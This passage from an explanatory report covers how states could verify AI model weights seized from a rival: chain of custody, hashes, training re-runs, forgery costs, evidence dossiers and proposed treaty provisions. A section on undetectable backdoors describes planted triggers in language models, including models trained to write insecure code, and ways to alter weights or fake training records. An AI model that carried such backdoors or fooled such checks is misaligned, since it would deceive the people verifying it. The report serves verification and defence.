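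Some seizing parties will refuse to give the weights to a laboratory nominated by a rival. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) offers a cryptographic proof that an answer came from a particular registered model as a possible solution. A laboratory can check the proof without having the weights. For Llama-2-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, the whole process took about 19 hours, but checking the proof took 46 seconds.

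However, that proof covered only five of the 163 parts into which the system had divided the calculation. If someone has falsified one part, a check of five chosen at random will miss it about 97 per cent of the time. A laboratory can ask for more parts, but this means more work for the seizing party. Such proofs also don't let the laboratory explore the model freely, so they are better suited to confirming a few disputed answers than to searching for hidden abilities.

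## Alteration or substitution before the first hash

Neither the custody record nor matching results from independent laboratories can show what happened to the weights before the first hash. Somebody could have edited or swapped them then, or staged the site where inspectors later found them. To check for this, examiners need something to compare the weights with, preferably something the seizing party has never controlled.

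### Staged servers

A US indictment unsealed on 19 March 2026 charges Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two associates, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun, with conspiring to send servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China. It alleges that the group staged a site for inspectors. An official quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said the scheme involved "staged dummy servers to mislead inspectors".

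*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, gives the fullest account. A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their end user, but large numbers of them went on to China in unmarked boxes. To deceive the manufacturer's compliance staff, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas of the servers, including some in a warehouse that the manufacturer audited in August 2025. The group allegedly reused some of the replicas for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker preparing the replicas, using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers.

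These are still allegations. Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Sun is due to be sentenced in September 2027, Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant.

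An inspector who photographed the stickers on such a dummy, sealed it and logged every transfer would have a flawless custody record for a replica. Inspectors looking for weights can make this trick harder by reading serial numbers electronically from the drives and chips, comparing them with the manufacturers' sales records, and switching the server on.

A working server with the wrong model on it would still pass those checks. A host government could replace a forbidden model with a harmless one the night before a visit. A seizing party could load a forbidden model onto a real server it had captured. Camera recordings from the days before could expose either act, provided the suspected side could not edit them.

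### Comparing the weights with another copy

Alteration is easiest to study when examiners have a second version of the model, because they can subtract one version from the other, tensor by tensor. If someone edited a single layer, the difference is zero everywhere outside that layer. Ordinary further training usually leaves small differences in almost every tensor.

LoRA, a training method that adds a small set of new weights, leaves a more specific pattern after someone merges those weights into the model. A matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 weights contains about 67 million numbers. At rank 16, a common LoRA setting, the whole change to that matrix is the product of two thin matrices with a total of 262,144 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, would split the difference between the original and altered matrices into 16 large components and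 a remainder no bigger than rounding errors. An examiner who finds this pattern in every layer can be fairly sure that someone changed the model with LoRA.

Subtracting one model's weights from the other's doesn't show which version came first. Suppose the seized model can design a weapon and the accused party produces a nearly identical one that can't. The seizing party may have added the ability, or the accused party may have removed it after learning of the seizure. The two edits would be the same change with the sign reversed, so the subtraction is consistent with either. Earlier checkpoints can help because they show the path that training took, and a dated hash of either version can help too. Without such evidence, examiners can describe the edit but can't determine who made it.

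If nobody has a second version, examiners can still compare the weights with known public models. Two models trained from different random starting points have almost unrelated weights, even if they share a design and much of their data. A model adapted from a public one usually stays close to it, and researchers use this similarity to trace a model's ancestry. A close match would help the accused party, as matching tensor hashes would.

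Without a reference to compare the weights against, examiners can learn very little. They might notice that one layer's numbers are spread differently from its neighbours', or that a tensor contains only a few distinct values because someone rounded it to 4 bits. Honest developers cause such irregularities too. They normally finish a model with several rounds of further training, and they sometimes merge models or patch single layers, so examiners should expect signs of late changes in genuine weights.

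Capability tests may not reveal a small edit either. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, interfered with the training of an image classifier and a language model with 4 billion weights, and changed each model's answers to all ten chosen inputs. The classifier's accuracy fell from 93.14 to 93.06 per cent, and the language model's moved by 0.024 percentage points.

A seizing party that wanted to incriminate a rival would more likely add an ability that tests can find. The laboratories would detect the ability and agree about it, but could not tell that the seizing party had added it.

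### Undetectable backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a secret trigger. An accused party could claim that the seizing party planted one, and would probably cite a theoretical paper by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. The paper concludes that "under standard cryptographic assumptions, detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", which summarises two theorems with different conditions.

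The first theorem applies to any model, but only to examiners with black-box access. It relies on digital signatures that nobody can forge. Even examiners who can query both the original and the backdoored model cannot, with any feasible amount of computing, find an input on which the two differ. Laboratories that hold seized weights can also inspect the network itself, and the theorem does not guarantee that the backdoor would stay hidden from them.

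The second theorem applies when examiners have the architecture, the weights and the training data, which is more than most seizures would yield. It holds only for particular learning methods that use random features, in which the software draws part of the network at random and trains the rest, and it relies on the assumed difficulty of certain mathematical problems. The malicious trainer can follow the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues call this result a proof of concept. Nobody has proved the same for a large language model trained in the usual way, so the theorem doesn't show that examiners are bound to miss a backdoor in seized weights, only that a clean inspection can't, in general, prove that a model has none.

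Later research has mostly narrowed the problem. In 2025 Goldwasser and three other researchers showed that, for some kinds of task, a defender can remove a backdoor without detecting it. This helps someone who wants to use a model safely, but an examiner who cleans a copy still doesn't know whether the exhibit had a backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted through corrupted training data are not cryptographic, so the 2022 guarantee would not cover them.

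In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained language models to write insecure code in response to a trigger, and found that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A follow-up found that a simple detector reading the models' internal values nearly always detected when they were about to misbehave. But the researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, and warned that the detector might not work on other backdoors.

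An undetectable backdoor cannot support an accusation until the seizing party reveals the trigger. Examiners should then ask how that party learned it. If the trigger appears in manuals or logs on the seized drives, the accused party needs to explain why it was there. If an intelligence officer announces a phrase that unlocks a forbidden ability without showing where the phrase came from, the most obvious explanation is that the officer's agency planted the backdoor.

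### Records that the seizing party does not control

The simplest independent reference is a copy of the weights from another site. Developers often keep a large model in several data centres. If inspectors collect a copy from a second site and its tensor hashes match those of the seized weights, the seizing party can't have altered its copy unless it also planted the second one. A match between two copies that the same agency obtained adds little, because the agency could have made both.

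**Recorded outputs** can serve the same purpose if people used the model before the seizure. A customer in a neutral country may have kept a year of prompts and answers, perhaps with the probabilities of the chosen tokens. Laboratories can run the same prompts through the seized weights and check whether the results agree within a tolerance set beforehand. This comparison would also expose a host government that shows inspectors a decoy and keeps the deployed model elsewhere.

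The seizing party should not have seen the records before the test, because it could have trained an imitation model on them until the answers matched. Prompts the party has never seen would probably expose the imitation, especially if the laboratories compare probabilities. Even genuine records may fail to match, because developers update deployed models without changing their names, and the customer may have used an older version. A secret military model may have no outside users to supply records.

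**Declared hashes** could come from a registry set up by treaty. Each government would submit a hash of every model its laboratories train above an agreed size, and the registry would date each entry. No such registry appears to exist yet. If a seized file matched a hash in one, the accused government could no longer call the weights altered or invented, because it would have declared exactly those weights before the seizure.

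The registry would help much less with the most likely accusation, that a government trained a model it never declared. It would show no match whether the accuser's weights were genuine or forged. If the registry held a hash of each tensor, a partial match with a declared model would at least narrow the dispute to who changed the other tensors.

A government could also submit the hash of a meaningless file and keep the real model off the register. To discourage this, inspectors could pick a few entries at random each year and ask to see the corresponding weights. Governments could hide their entries with secret random numbers, as a seizing party can hide its manifest's hash.

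**Snapshots logged by chips** would catch undeclared models too. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a record of the weights in their memory, so that inspectors could later check what the chips had been training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a version in which a secure processor sits next to the AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the work that the operator declared. They estimated that engineers could design and test one form of this in less than two years and fit it to existing chips, though most of the methods they surveyed would need years of research first.

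Matching a snapshot to a seized checkpoint would take some work because training keeps changing the weights. If the developer saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and a chip logged its memory at a random step, the two would match only one time in 1,000. Examiners would usually have to rerun training from the nearest earlier checkpoint to the logged step. If the chip had saved only a hash, they would also have to reproduce the rounding exactly.

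Anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can sign false snapshots. An American company designs most of the advanced chips, so if the United States were the accuser, a rival could say that the designer had kept the keys. A logging processor that both sides had helped to design and inspect would be harder to dismiss.

### Re-running parts of the training

Checkpoints and training records allow a stronger test than any of these comparisons, because examiners can check whether the recorded training produces the recorded weights. They can repeat a short stretch of training from a saved state and get the same result, apart from rounding errors. Repeating the whole run from a new starting point wouldn't work as a test. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) explains that two honest runs that start from different random numbers end with different weights, and both are valid.

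The examiners divide the recorded run into segments and proceed as follows:

1. The party presenting the records publishes a hash that covers all of them.
2. The examiners pick segments using a random value that did not exist before, such as the hash of the next Bitcoin block.
3. For each segment, they load the checkpoint at its start, including the optimizer state (the running averages that training software keeps for each weight).
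4. They train on the recorded data in the recorded order.
5. They compare the result with the checkpoint at the segment's end.

Suppose a forger made up a share *f* of the segments and a forged segment always fails the test. If the examiners make *k* independent random draws, they miss the forgery with probability (1 − *f*)ᵏ and catch it with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ. With 5 per cent of the segments forged and 50 draws, they miss it with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08, and catch it about 92 per cent of the time. The chance of catching it is slightly higher if they never draw the same segment twice.

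| Share of the run forged | Chance of catching it with 50 draws | Draws needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 99.5 per cent | 29 |
| 5 per cent | 92.3 per cent | 59 |
| 1 per cent | 39.5 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 4.9 per cent | 2,995 |

The last row matters most for altered weights. A seizing party may need only 500 extra training steps to add a forbidden ability to a model trained for 500,000 steps, or 0.1 per cent of the original run. Random draws would probably miss those steps, so examiners should always re-run the final segments as well. Re-running them won't expose a forger who did the extra training and kept accurate records of it, because every segment would pass. Examiners would again have to establish who trained the model and when.

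A seized archive may also have too few checkpoints to test without heavy computation. If it holds 50 from a run of 500,000 steps, each segment is 10,000 steps long, and re-running ten segments would repeat a fifth of the original training. Examiners could instead re-run the first 50 steps after each checkpoint and compare the model's error with the values in the training log. This takes 0.5 per cent of the original computation but leaves most of every segment unchecked. If the original run used 20,000 chips for 90 days, the test would still occupy 1,000 chips for nine days.

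Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running declared work in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak their secrets, but admit that such a place is "a tall order". The examiners need the training data as well as the weights, and the accused party may have stored the data somewhere the raid did not reach.

### Three systems tested in 2026

Researchers have built systems that keep the necessary records while a model trains. SciCheck lets one scientist verify another's training run. OVIG is meant for companies that pay someone else to train a model. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that produces a certificate outsiders can check without learning how the trainer works.

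| | SciCheck | OVIG | Training Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 500,000 weights | 4 billion weights, with about 25 million in training in most tests | 2 billion weights |
| What it re-runs | Ten segments of 50 steps | Random intervals, often of 2,000 steps | 1 per cent of single steps |
| Main result | Caught all runs with corrupted data or updates, but missed many with 10 per cent fabricated | No tested attack succeeded | Near-certain detection of data changes large enough to matter |
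| Extra cost | 1.5 to 2.3 times one retraining | 14.3 per cent more computation | Up to 19 per cent more training time |
| Whom or what it trusts | The verifying scientist | Most members of a committee | A protected program on the trainer's machines |

Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula by fabricating part of each run, repeating genuine statistics with added noise. When examiners draw ten segments, the formula predicts that at most 35 per cent of runs with a tenth of their segments fabricated will pass. Between 31 and 49 per cent passed, depending on the type of model. The highest figure was mostly due to chance in the draws. In one case the examiners drew a partly fabricated segment, but it passed because the allowance for rounding was too large. When the researchers fabricated 30 per cent of the segments, only 2 to 4 per cent of runs passed.

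The same experiments show that a training log proves little unless someone re-runs the training. Given a fabricated log and an honest one, three statistical detectors each rated the fabricated log more suspicious at most 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It is therefore easy to fake the smooth, realistic record of a model's falling error that a seizing party might present as proof of a long training run.

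SciCheck's rules also do not require the segments to form one continuous run ending at the submitted model. Somebody could record an honest run, attach the records to a different model, and pass every draw. This gap would matter greatly in a dispute over seized weights. Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking that the end of each segment has the same hash as the start of the next, and that the last hash matches the submitted weights. OVIG already links its intervals this way, from the declared starting model to the returned one. *Training Witnesses* requires the final checkpoint to match an entry in its record.

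OVIG deals with rounding by comparing gradients, the changes that training would make next, at the end of each interval. Its designers measured how much honest gradients differed across ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD, and set the limit at three times that difference. Even without this threefold margin, the check rejected fewer than 0.5 per cent of honest intervals under unchanged settings. Attackers who knew the rule pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers as hard as the limit allowed, but never succeeded. Without the check, 86 per cent of the same attacks on the language model worked. An older method that compares the weights themselves failed to stop any of these attacks when the intervals were 2,000 steps long.

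Sparse records also make storage practical. For a planned run of a million steps, keeping evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduces the storage needed from about 90 tebibytes to 46 gibibytes. But OVIG discourages cheating by making the trainer pay a deposit, which it loses if caught. Su and colleagues calculate deposits of a few hundred or a few thousand dollars for their example, and no realistic sum would deter a government with a forbidden weapons programme. Su and colleagues also leave out attacks on the optimizer state, and warn that a limit set for one combination of model and hardware may not suit another.

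*Training Witnesses* records a small summary of the weights before and after every training step by projecting them onto a few fixed directions. Changing even a few weights is very likely to change the summary. Liu and Sharma attacked their own method by altering a 100-million-weight model while trying to keep the summary unchanged, and the method detected every altered version they report. The record can also show whether a particular text was in the training data. An accused government could use this to argue that its declared run never included the weapons manuals that the seized model seems to have learned.

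The weak point is the program that signs the record. In the fast version, it runs on the trainer's computers, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't copy its secret code or change its behaviour. Cryptographers have broken many programs that hide keys this way, including the early design that Liu and Sharma cite, and an intelligence service could probably break one too. A slower version replaces that assumption with a cryptographic proof.

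None of these tests used a model close to the size of a leading one. A model with one trillion weights is 500 times as large as the biggest one in *Training Witnesses*, which ran on two GPUs, and two million times as large as SciCheck's. All three systems also need the trainer to keep special records from the first step, which a government hiding a training run would not do. They could still protect a government that trains openly under an agreement. If a rival presented an altered copy of that government's model, the government could show that the altered weights appear nowhere in its training records.

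Examiners who re-run the training can also miss a backdoor that the trainer planted by tampering only with the random numbers, as in the second theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues. If they start from the same numbers, they will get the same backdoored model and approve it. An agreement could prevent this by requiring trainers to take their random numbers from a public source that nobody can predict.

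### Whether a forgery would cost too much

An accuser may answer all these doubts by arguing that few governments would pay to train a leading model as a fake, or could keep it secret. Training one takes thousands of chips and months of work and can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and hundreds of people would know about it.

The argument is strong when the accuser has no advanced AI industry. An international inspectorate, or a small state that received the weights from a defector, couldn't train such a model in secret. But the most likely accusers of a major AI power are other major AI powers, whose companies already have models of the required size. A company could hand one over at almost no cost, and a few engineers could change the file format, remove the developer's name from the model's answers and save the result on a captured drive.

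Even a forger that had to train the model from scratch might be able to afford it. The United States spends about 100 billion dollars a year on intelligence, so a forgery costing 300 million dollars would take 0.3 per cent of one year's budget. The cost of training a model to a given level of ability also falls quickly as methods and chips improve, so it is cheap to fabricate a model that would have been impressive three years earlier.

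Adapting an open-weight model is cheaper still. For a model of a given size, the cost of training grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens it processes. If the developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens for 100 million dollars, further training on 100 million tokens would cost about 700 dollars in computing. Preparing the data and paying the staff would cost far more, but an intelligence agency could easily afford the total.

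This cheap forgery is also the easiest to expose, because examiners can compare the exhibit with every large public model. A forgery made from the accuser's own unpublished models is harder to detect. A neutral examiner could compare the exhibit with those models in a secure room and announce only whether any are related to it. The accuser's companies would have to agree, and they could leave a model off the list, just as an accused government could. An accuser that refuses even this comparison can't rely much on the cost argument.

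Requiring a complete series of checkpoints makes forgery harder for someone who has only a finished model, since they would have to invent earlier stages that survive re-running. It doesn't make forgery harder for a company that kept its own checkpoints. Some open projects also publish theirs. Pythia, a family of small language models released in 2023, comes with 154 checkpoints per model and the order of its training data. Nguyen and colleagues also cite studies in which forgers used less computation than honest training requires to make records that passed an earlier re-running test, but they did not test SciCheck against such forgers.

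An accuser who forges weights may find it harder to keep the work secret than to obtain the computing power. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective ways of checking claims about AI development, and both could also expose a forgery. A forgery made from an existing model might leave only five potential witnesses, but one that required a new training run would leave hundreds, along with electricity bills and chip orders.

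## Assembling a file that a rival state can check

A seizing party that wants to convince a rival state must provide, along with the weights, a dossier that backs each claim with a document. Someone outside the seizing party's control must be able to check each document.

The file's claims should be narrow enough for a rival state to test. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, write that arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can check for themselves. For example, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz see no comparable way to detect in advance what harm an AI system might do. But a rival's engineers can repeat some measurements of a model,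 such as its hash or the probability it gives to a word. Judgements such as "this model is a weapon" belong in a separate document, so that the accused party can't dismiss the measurements along with them.

| Claim | Supporting documents | Objection they answer | Who can check | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Seizure:** the files were on this server at this time | Photographs, serial numbers, witness statements, video | The seizing party found a different model, or none | Site staff, outside observers, the drive's manufacturer | Somebody may have put the files there earlier |
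| **Copying:** the copy is exact, and readers know what it leaves out | Copying log with errors and tool versions, listing of the whole store | The seizing party left out files that change the meaning | A laboratory with the drive or its image | Other servers may hold relevant files |
| **Hashes:** nobody has changed the files since this date | Manifest, its hash, timestamps from several countries | Later alteration | Anyone with a copy of the files | Anything may have happened before the first timestamp |
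| **Custody:** these people held the drive, without a gap | Log, photographs of seals, entries sent abroad the same day | A swap on the way to the laboratory | The signatories and the institutions that received the entries | The signatories may have colluded |
| **Outside examination:** experts found no trace of planting or editing | The examiners' contract, hashes and full technical report | Planted files or false dates | Other examiners with the image | A skilled forger may have left no traces |
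| **Replication:** the model has the abilities described | Software package, prompts, tolerances set beforehand, every laboratory's results | Invented or exaggerated test results | Laboratories that both sides nominate | The seizing party may have added the ability |
| **Origin:** the accused party trained the model | Checkpoints, training data and logs, re-run segments, comparisons with other models | Fabrication, or a model that somebody downloaded or stole | Laboratories with enough chips and the training data | A developer could present its own checkpoints as a rival's |

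A list of any withheld documents, with the reasons, belongs in the dossier too.

Every row leaves some doubt, and a rival can't reasonably demand a dossier that leaves none. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, similarly thinks that devices for monitoring AI chips don't have to prevent a state from tampering with them, as long as tampering leaves evidence, and compares this with the standard of nuclear inspections. A dossier can meet the same standard if forging it would have required deceiving or recruiting people who can be questioned by the accused party or by a state that trusts neither side.

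### Two invented cases

Suppose a treaty limits the size of training runs and lets inspectors copy suspicious models. On 12 May, six inspectors visit a data centre and find a model with one trillion weights, stored in 400 files. Two officials of the host state watch them connect new drives and make three copies of the files, the training logs and a listing of everything else in the store. Each side computes the hashes on its own laptop. The hashes match, and both sides sign the manifest. One copy stays with the host, one goes to a laboratory, and one goes into storage as a reference copy, under a seal from each side. By evening, timestamping services in four countries have dated the manifest's hash.

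**A secret copy.** Suppose that an intelligence service breaks into the network of a similar data centre in February. Its officers copy the 400 files over nine nights to avoid attention. Analysts study the model for eight months on the service's own computers. In October the government announces that a rival has broken the treaty, publishes the hashes and offers the weights to outside laboratories. It keeps the method of entry secret because the service is still using it elsewhere.

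| Row | Treaty inspection | Secret copy |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure | Filled: host officials watched and signed | Empty: only the service's officers were there |
| Copying | Filled, with a listing of the store | Partly filled: outsiders can't compare the copy with the source |
| Hashes | Filled from 12 May | Filled only from October |
| Custody | Filled, with signatures from both sides | Empty for outsiders: the log is secret |
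| Outside examination | Mostly filled: examiners have the files and logs, and can ask to see the server | Partly filled: examiners have the files but no drive |
| Replication | Filled | Filled |
| Origin | Partly filled: the training logs need checking against the host's other records | Weak: any logs passed through the service's hands |

In May, the host state can't credibly deny that the files were on its server. It can still say they belonged to a foreign customer who rented the machines, or an intruder planted them the week before. But the evidence for either story would be in its own records, so other governments can ask to see those records and draw conclusions from a refusal.

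The government that reveals the secret copy in October can't fill the rows for seizure and custody, because the only witnesses work for its own intelligence service. Its row for hashes starts eight months too late, a gap the service could have avoided by having a concealed hash timestamped abroad in February. The accused party could then have objected only to the nine nights of copying and whatever happened before the timestamp.

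Replication is the only row where the secret copy provides evidence as good as the inspection's. Journalists may find this evidence the most impressive, since several laboratories can announce that the model does what the government said it would. But the laboratories would get the same results if the service had altered the model in June.

### Counting independent checks

A calculation shows how much it matters who controls each check. Suppose an undecided reader puts the odds that the exhibit is genuine at 1 to 4 (a 20 per cent probability), where "genuine" means that the weights came from the named site and nobody has changed them since.

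The strength of a check is its likelihood ratio: the chance that a genuine exhibit passes, divided by the chance that a forged one does. Say that a genuine exhibit always passes both of two checks. A forged one passes the first 20 per cent of the time and the second 25 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratios are then 1 / 0.20 = 5 and 1 / 0.25 = 4. If the checks are independent and the exhibit passes both, the reader multiplies:

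(1 / 4) × 5 × 4 = 5

The odds are now 5 to 1 that the exhibit is genuine, or about 83 per cent.

The reader may multiply by 4 only if forged exhibits that have passed the first check still fail the second 75 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that the seizing party controls both checks, with the same staff, computers and records. Whatever got a forgery through the first may get it through the second as well. The second check then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the reader is left with

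(1 / 4) × 5 × 1 = 5 / 4

These odds of 5 to 4 correspond to a probability of about 56 per cent, little better than a coin toss. A more hostile reader would say that the seizing party could rig the first result too, and would keep the odds at 1 to 4.

Even a modest suspicion of collusion weakens the evidence considerably. Suppose the reader sees a one in ten chance that a forger could rig both results, and otherwise treats the checks as independent. A forged exhibit then passes both with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.145. The combined likelihood ratio falls from 20 to about 6.9, and the final odds fall from 5:1 to about 1.7:1. If the same forger could rig any further checks too, adding more of them would never raise the odds above 2.5:1. Replacing one of the checks with one that the forger could not have rigged would help more.

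Nobody has measured how often forged weights pass such checks, so these figures are only illustrative, but they still help in reading a dossier. In the second invented case, the service's custody log, internal hashes and officers' testimony all come from one agency, so a cautious reader would count them as one check. Even three independent laboratories replicating the model's abilities would add almost nothing to the odds that it is genuine. A customer's record of the model's answers from before February, or a second copy that inspectors collect themselves, could raise those odds a great deal.

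### Where to examine the weights

Full release would let any engineer with enough chips test the weights, so no government could claim that the seizing party had picked friendly examiners. But nobody can withdraw a model after publishing it. If the charge is that a state trained a model capable of designing weapons, the accuser would be handing that model to everyone. Full release would also expose the developer's trade secrets, and perhaps a hidden mark that identifies the source. It makes sense if the weights are already public, or if the model is weaker than models anyone can download.

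Using a neutral laboratory limits the spread of the weights to one more copy, but every intelligence service that wants the model would target it, and few universities could keep them out. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect states to more readily trust a third party than a rival not to steal information or sabotage equipment. They add that a third party may take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence capabilities of a major state. As one compromise, they mention a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

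In a joint team, experts from both sides work on the same copy and watch each other's tests. This does the most to answer Russia's complaint after the Salisbury poisoning that it had been excluded. It is also the most dangerous arrangement for a source, since the accused party would send people who know exactly which traces to look for. The accused party also risks exposing itself, because an engineer who asks for one particular layer in the first hour has probably seen the model before.

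The last option is a secure room that no copy leaves. Baker and colleagues describe a version for routine inspections, which they call a trusted cluster. The inspected state guards the outer room, searches people on their way out, watches the screens and blocks radio signals, if necessary with a metal cage around the equipment. The inspecting side supplies and operates the computers so it can trust the results.

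Some of these roles change for seized weights. The seizing party wants to stop further copies from leaving, so it has a reason to guard the door. The accused party doubts the results, so it should be able to bring its own computers. Each side could suspect the other's machines of producing false outputs. They can test this by running the same prompts on both sets of machines and comparing the probabilities.

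The guards can also limit how much data leaves the room. At 10 kilobytes a day, smuggling out 2 terabytes of weights through the permitted reports would take more than 500,000 years. But Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm or a little of the training data.

Software could do some of the guards' work, but for now a secure room still needs guards and locked doors. Scher and Thiergart discuss protected areas inside chips that run only code both sides have approved, so that neither side sees the other's secrets, but they doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. Ansari finds more generally that the hardware most useful for verifying treaties is the least mature, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment.

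For a model that is both dangerous and unpublished, the best arrangement is probably for a joint team to work in a secure room in a third state. The team would publish the hashes, the test procedure and its results, but not the weights. In the first invented case, the host already has a copy, so sharing the room reveals little. In the second, the seizing party would first have to check the files for anything that could identify a source. If it removes something, it should publish hashes from before and after, and let a neutral examiner see what was removed.

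### What proposed AI agreements say

A treaty could settle many of these questions before anyone seizes a model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, drafted the articles of one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist yet. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, and a technical body would do the daily work.

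**Inspections.** American and Chinese inspectors would be present at every site that trains a model above the lower limit, but they could not take storage devices or data away. The inspectors in the first invented case could not have left such a site with their drives. The technical body could instead ask for checkpoints, including the finished model. This would create a good record of the transfer, but the host would choose which files to send and could send a decoy.

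The draft allows challenge inspections of suspected secret sites, based on "credible information". The host must open the site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's call, and both the host and the state that asked for the inspection must approve the inspectors. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. These measures could stop someone from driving away with the servers, but not from erasing them.

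The council must also agree by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues took the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model, but under that treaty a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it.

The draft encourages states to report what their intelligence services discover, and it protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum. The technical body must guard confidential information, but it must also give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. If a third state gave the body a checkpoint from a Chinese defector, China would receive it too. The body may reveal a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary, but the checkpoint itself could identify the defector. Many intelligence services would probably keep such evidence to themselves.

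**Disputed evidence.** A state that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. Five days is ample time to compare a hash with a list of known models, but not enough to examine a drive or repeat part of a training run. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the Executive Council can hold closed technical sessions, ask for more documents or consider a challenge inspection.

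The stakes are much higher under the article on "Protective Actions". If there is "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, a state may, as a last resort, sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its equipment. Other parties agree not to retaliate against measured actions that meet the agreement's conditions. The attacking state must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, but the required contents don't include the evidence. The council reviews the action afterwards. A convincing forgery could therefore help justify an attack, and examination of the evidence might begin only after the original servers were gone.

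The draft does not list "credible evidence" among its definitions, and it appears to leave several other questions about seized weights open:

- **Legality.** The draft counts cyber operations among the means that states may use to check on each other, provided they follow international law. It is unclear whether that covers copying a model from a rival's network.
- **Preservation.** A state that seizes chips may also obtain the weights stored with them, but the article that permits the seizure has no rules for copying, hashing or sealing them.
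- **Access.** The technical body can test declared models, and other states may see a model only with its owner's permission. If the accused government denies that a seized model is its own, nobody can say whose permission the examiners need.
- **Burden of proof.** The draft doesn't say whether the accuser must show that the weights are genuine or the accused must show that they are not.

In a broader report, published in July 2025 and based partly on 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure power use and similar signals, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They rate intelligence as more adversarial than the other layers and "harder for third parties to verify". This difficulty is the main weakness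 of the second invented case.

They suggest that a state with weak intelligence services could trust the United States to watch China, and China to watch the United States, because each has an interest in catching the other. But a strong interest in catching a rival is also a motive to exaggerate or invent a violation. A third state therefore has good reason to believe that the United States would look hard for a secret Chinese model, but much less reason to believe every American report of finding one.

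Baker and colleagues list five responses to inconclusive evidence, from mildest to harshest: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive inspection, a temporary shutdown of the suspect's AI chips, and partial penalties or threats. For the secret copy, the first three would give the accused party a chance to explain and inspectors a chance to find the same weights themselves. A shutdown would stop any training on the declared chips, but would be very expensive if the accusation were false.

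Baker and colleagues discuss chain of custody for chips, which inspectors would track from factory to destruction by random sampling. These records could show who owned the server where a model was found. Their report doesn't appear to set out comparable rules for weights that one state takes from another.

### The US–China talks

The two governments that these proposals depend on have begun to talk about AI emergencies. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026, and that the proposal left out export controls on chips. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, write that the system would cover AI incidents that threaten national security and that mistrust is one of the obstacles.

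Later that week, at a summit in Washington, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as ChinaTechNews.com reported in *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. On 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. He said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in control of them.

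Neither government appears to have published any terms for sharing or checking evidence. A channel for rapid warnings could still be useful in a dispute over weights, because a government could use it to send the hashes of the manifest and the separate files and ask for an explanation before accusing anyone in public. The message would also reveal that a copy had leaked, so the sender should first secure its timestamps and make sure the other side can't reach its source.
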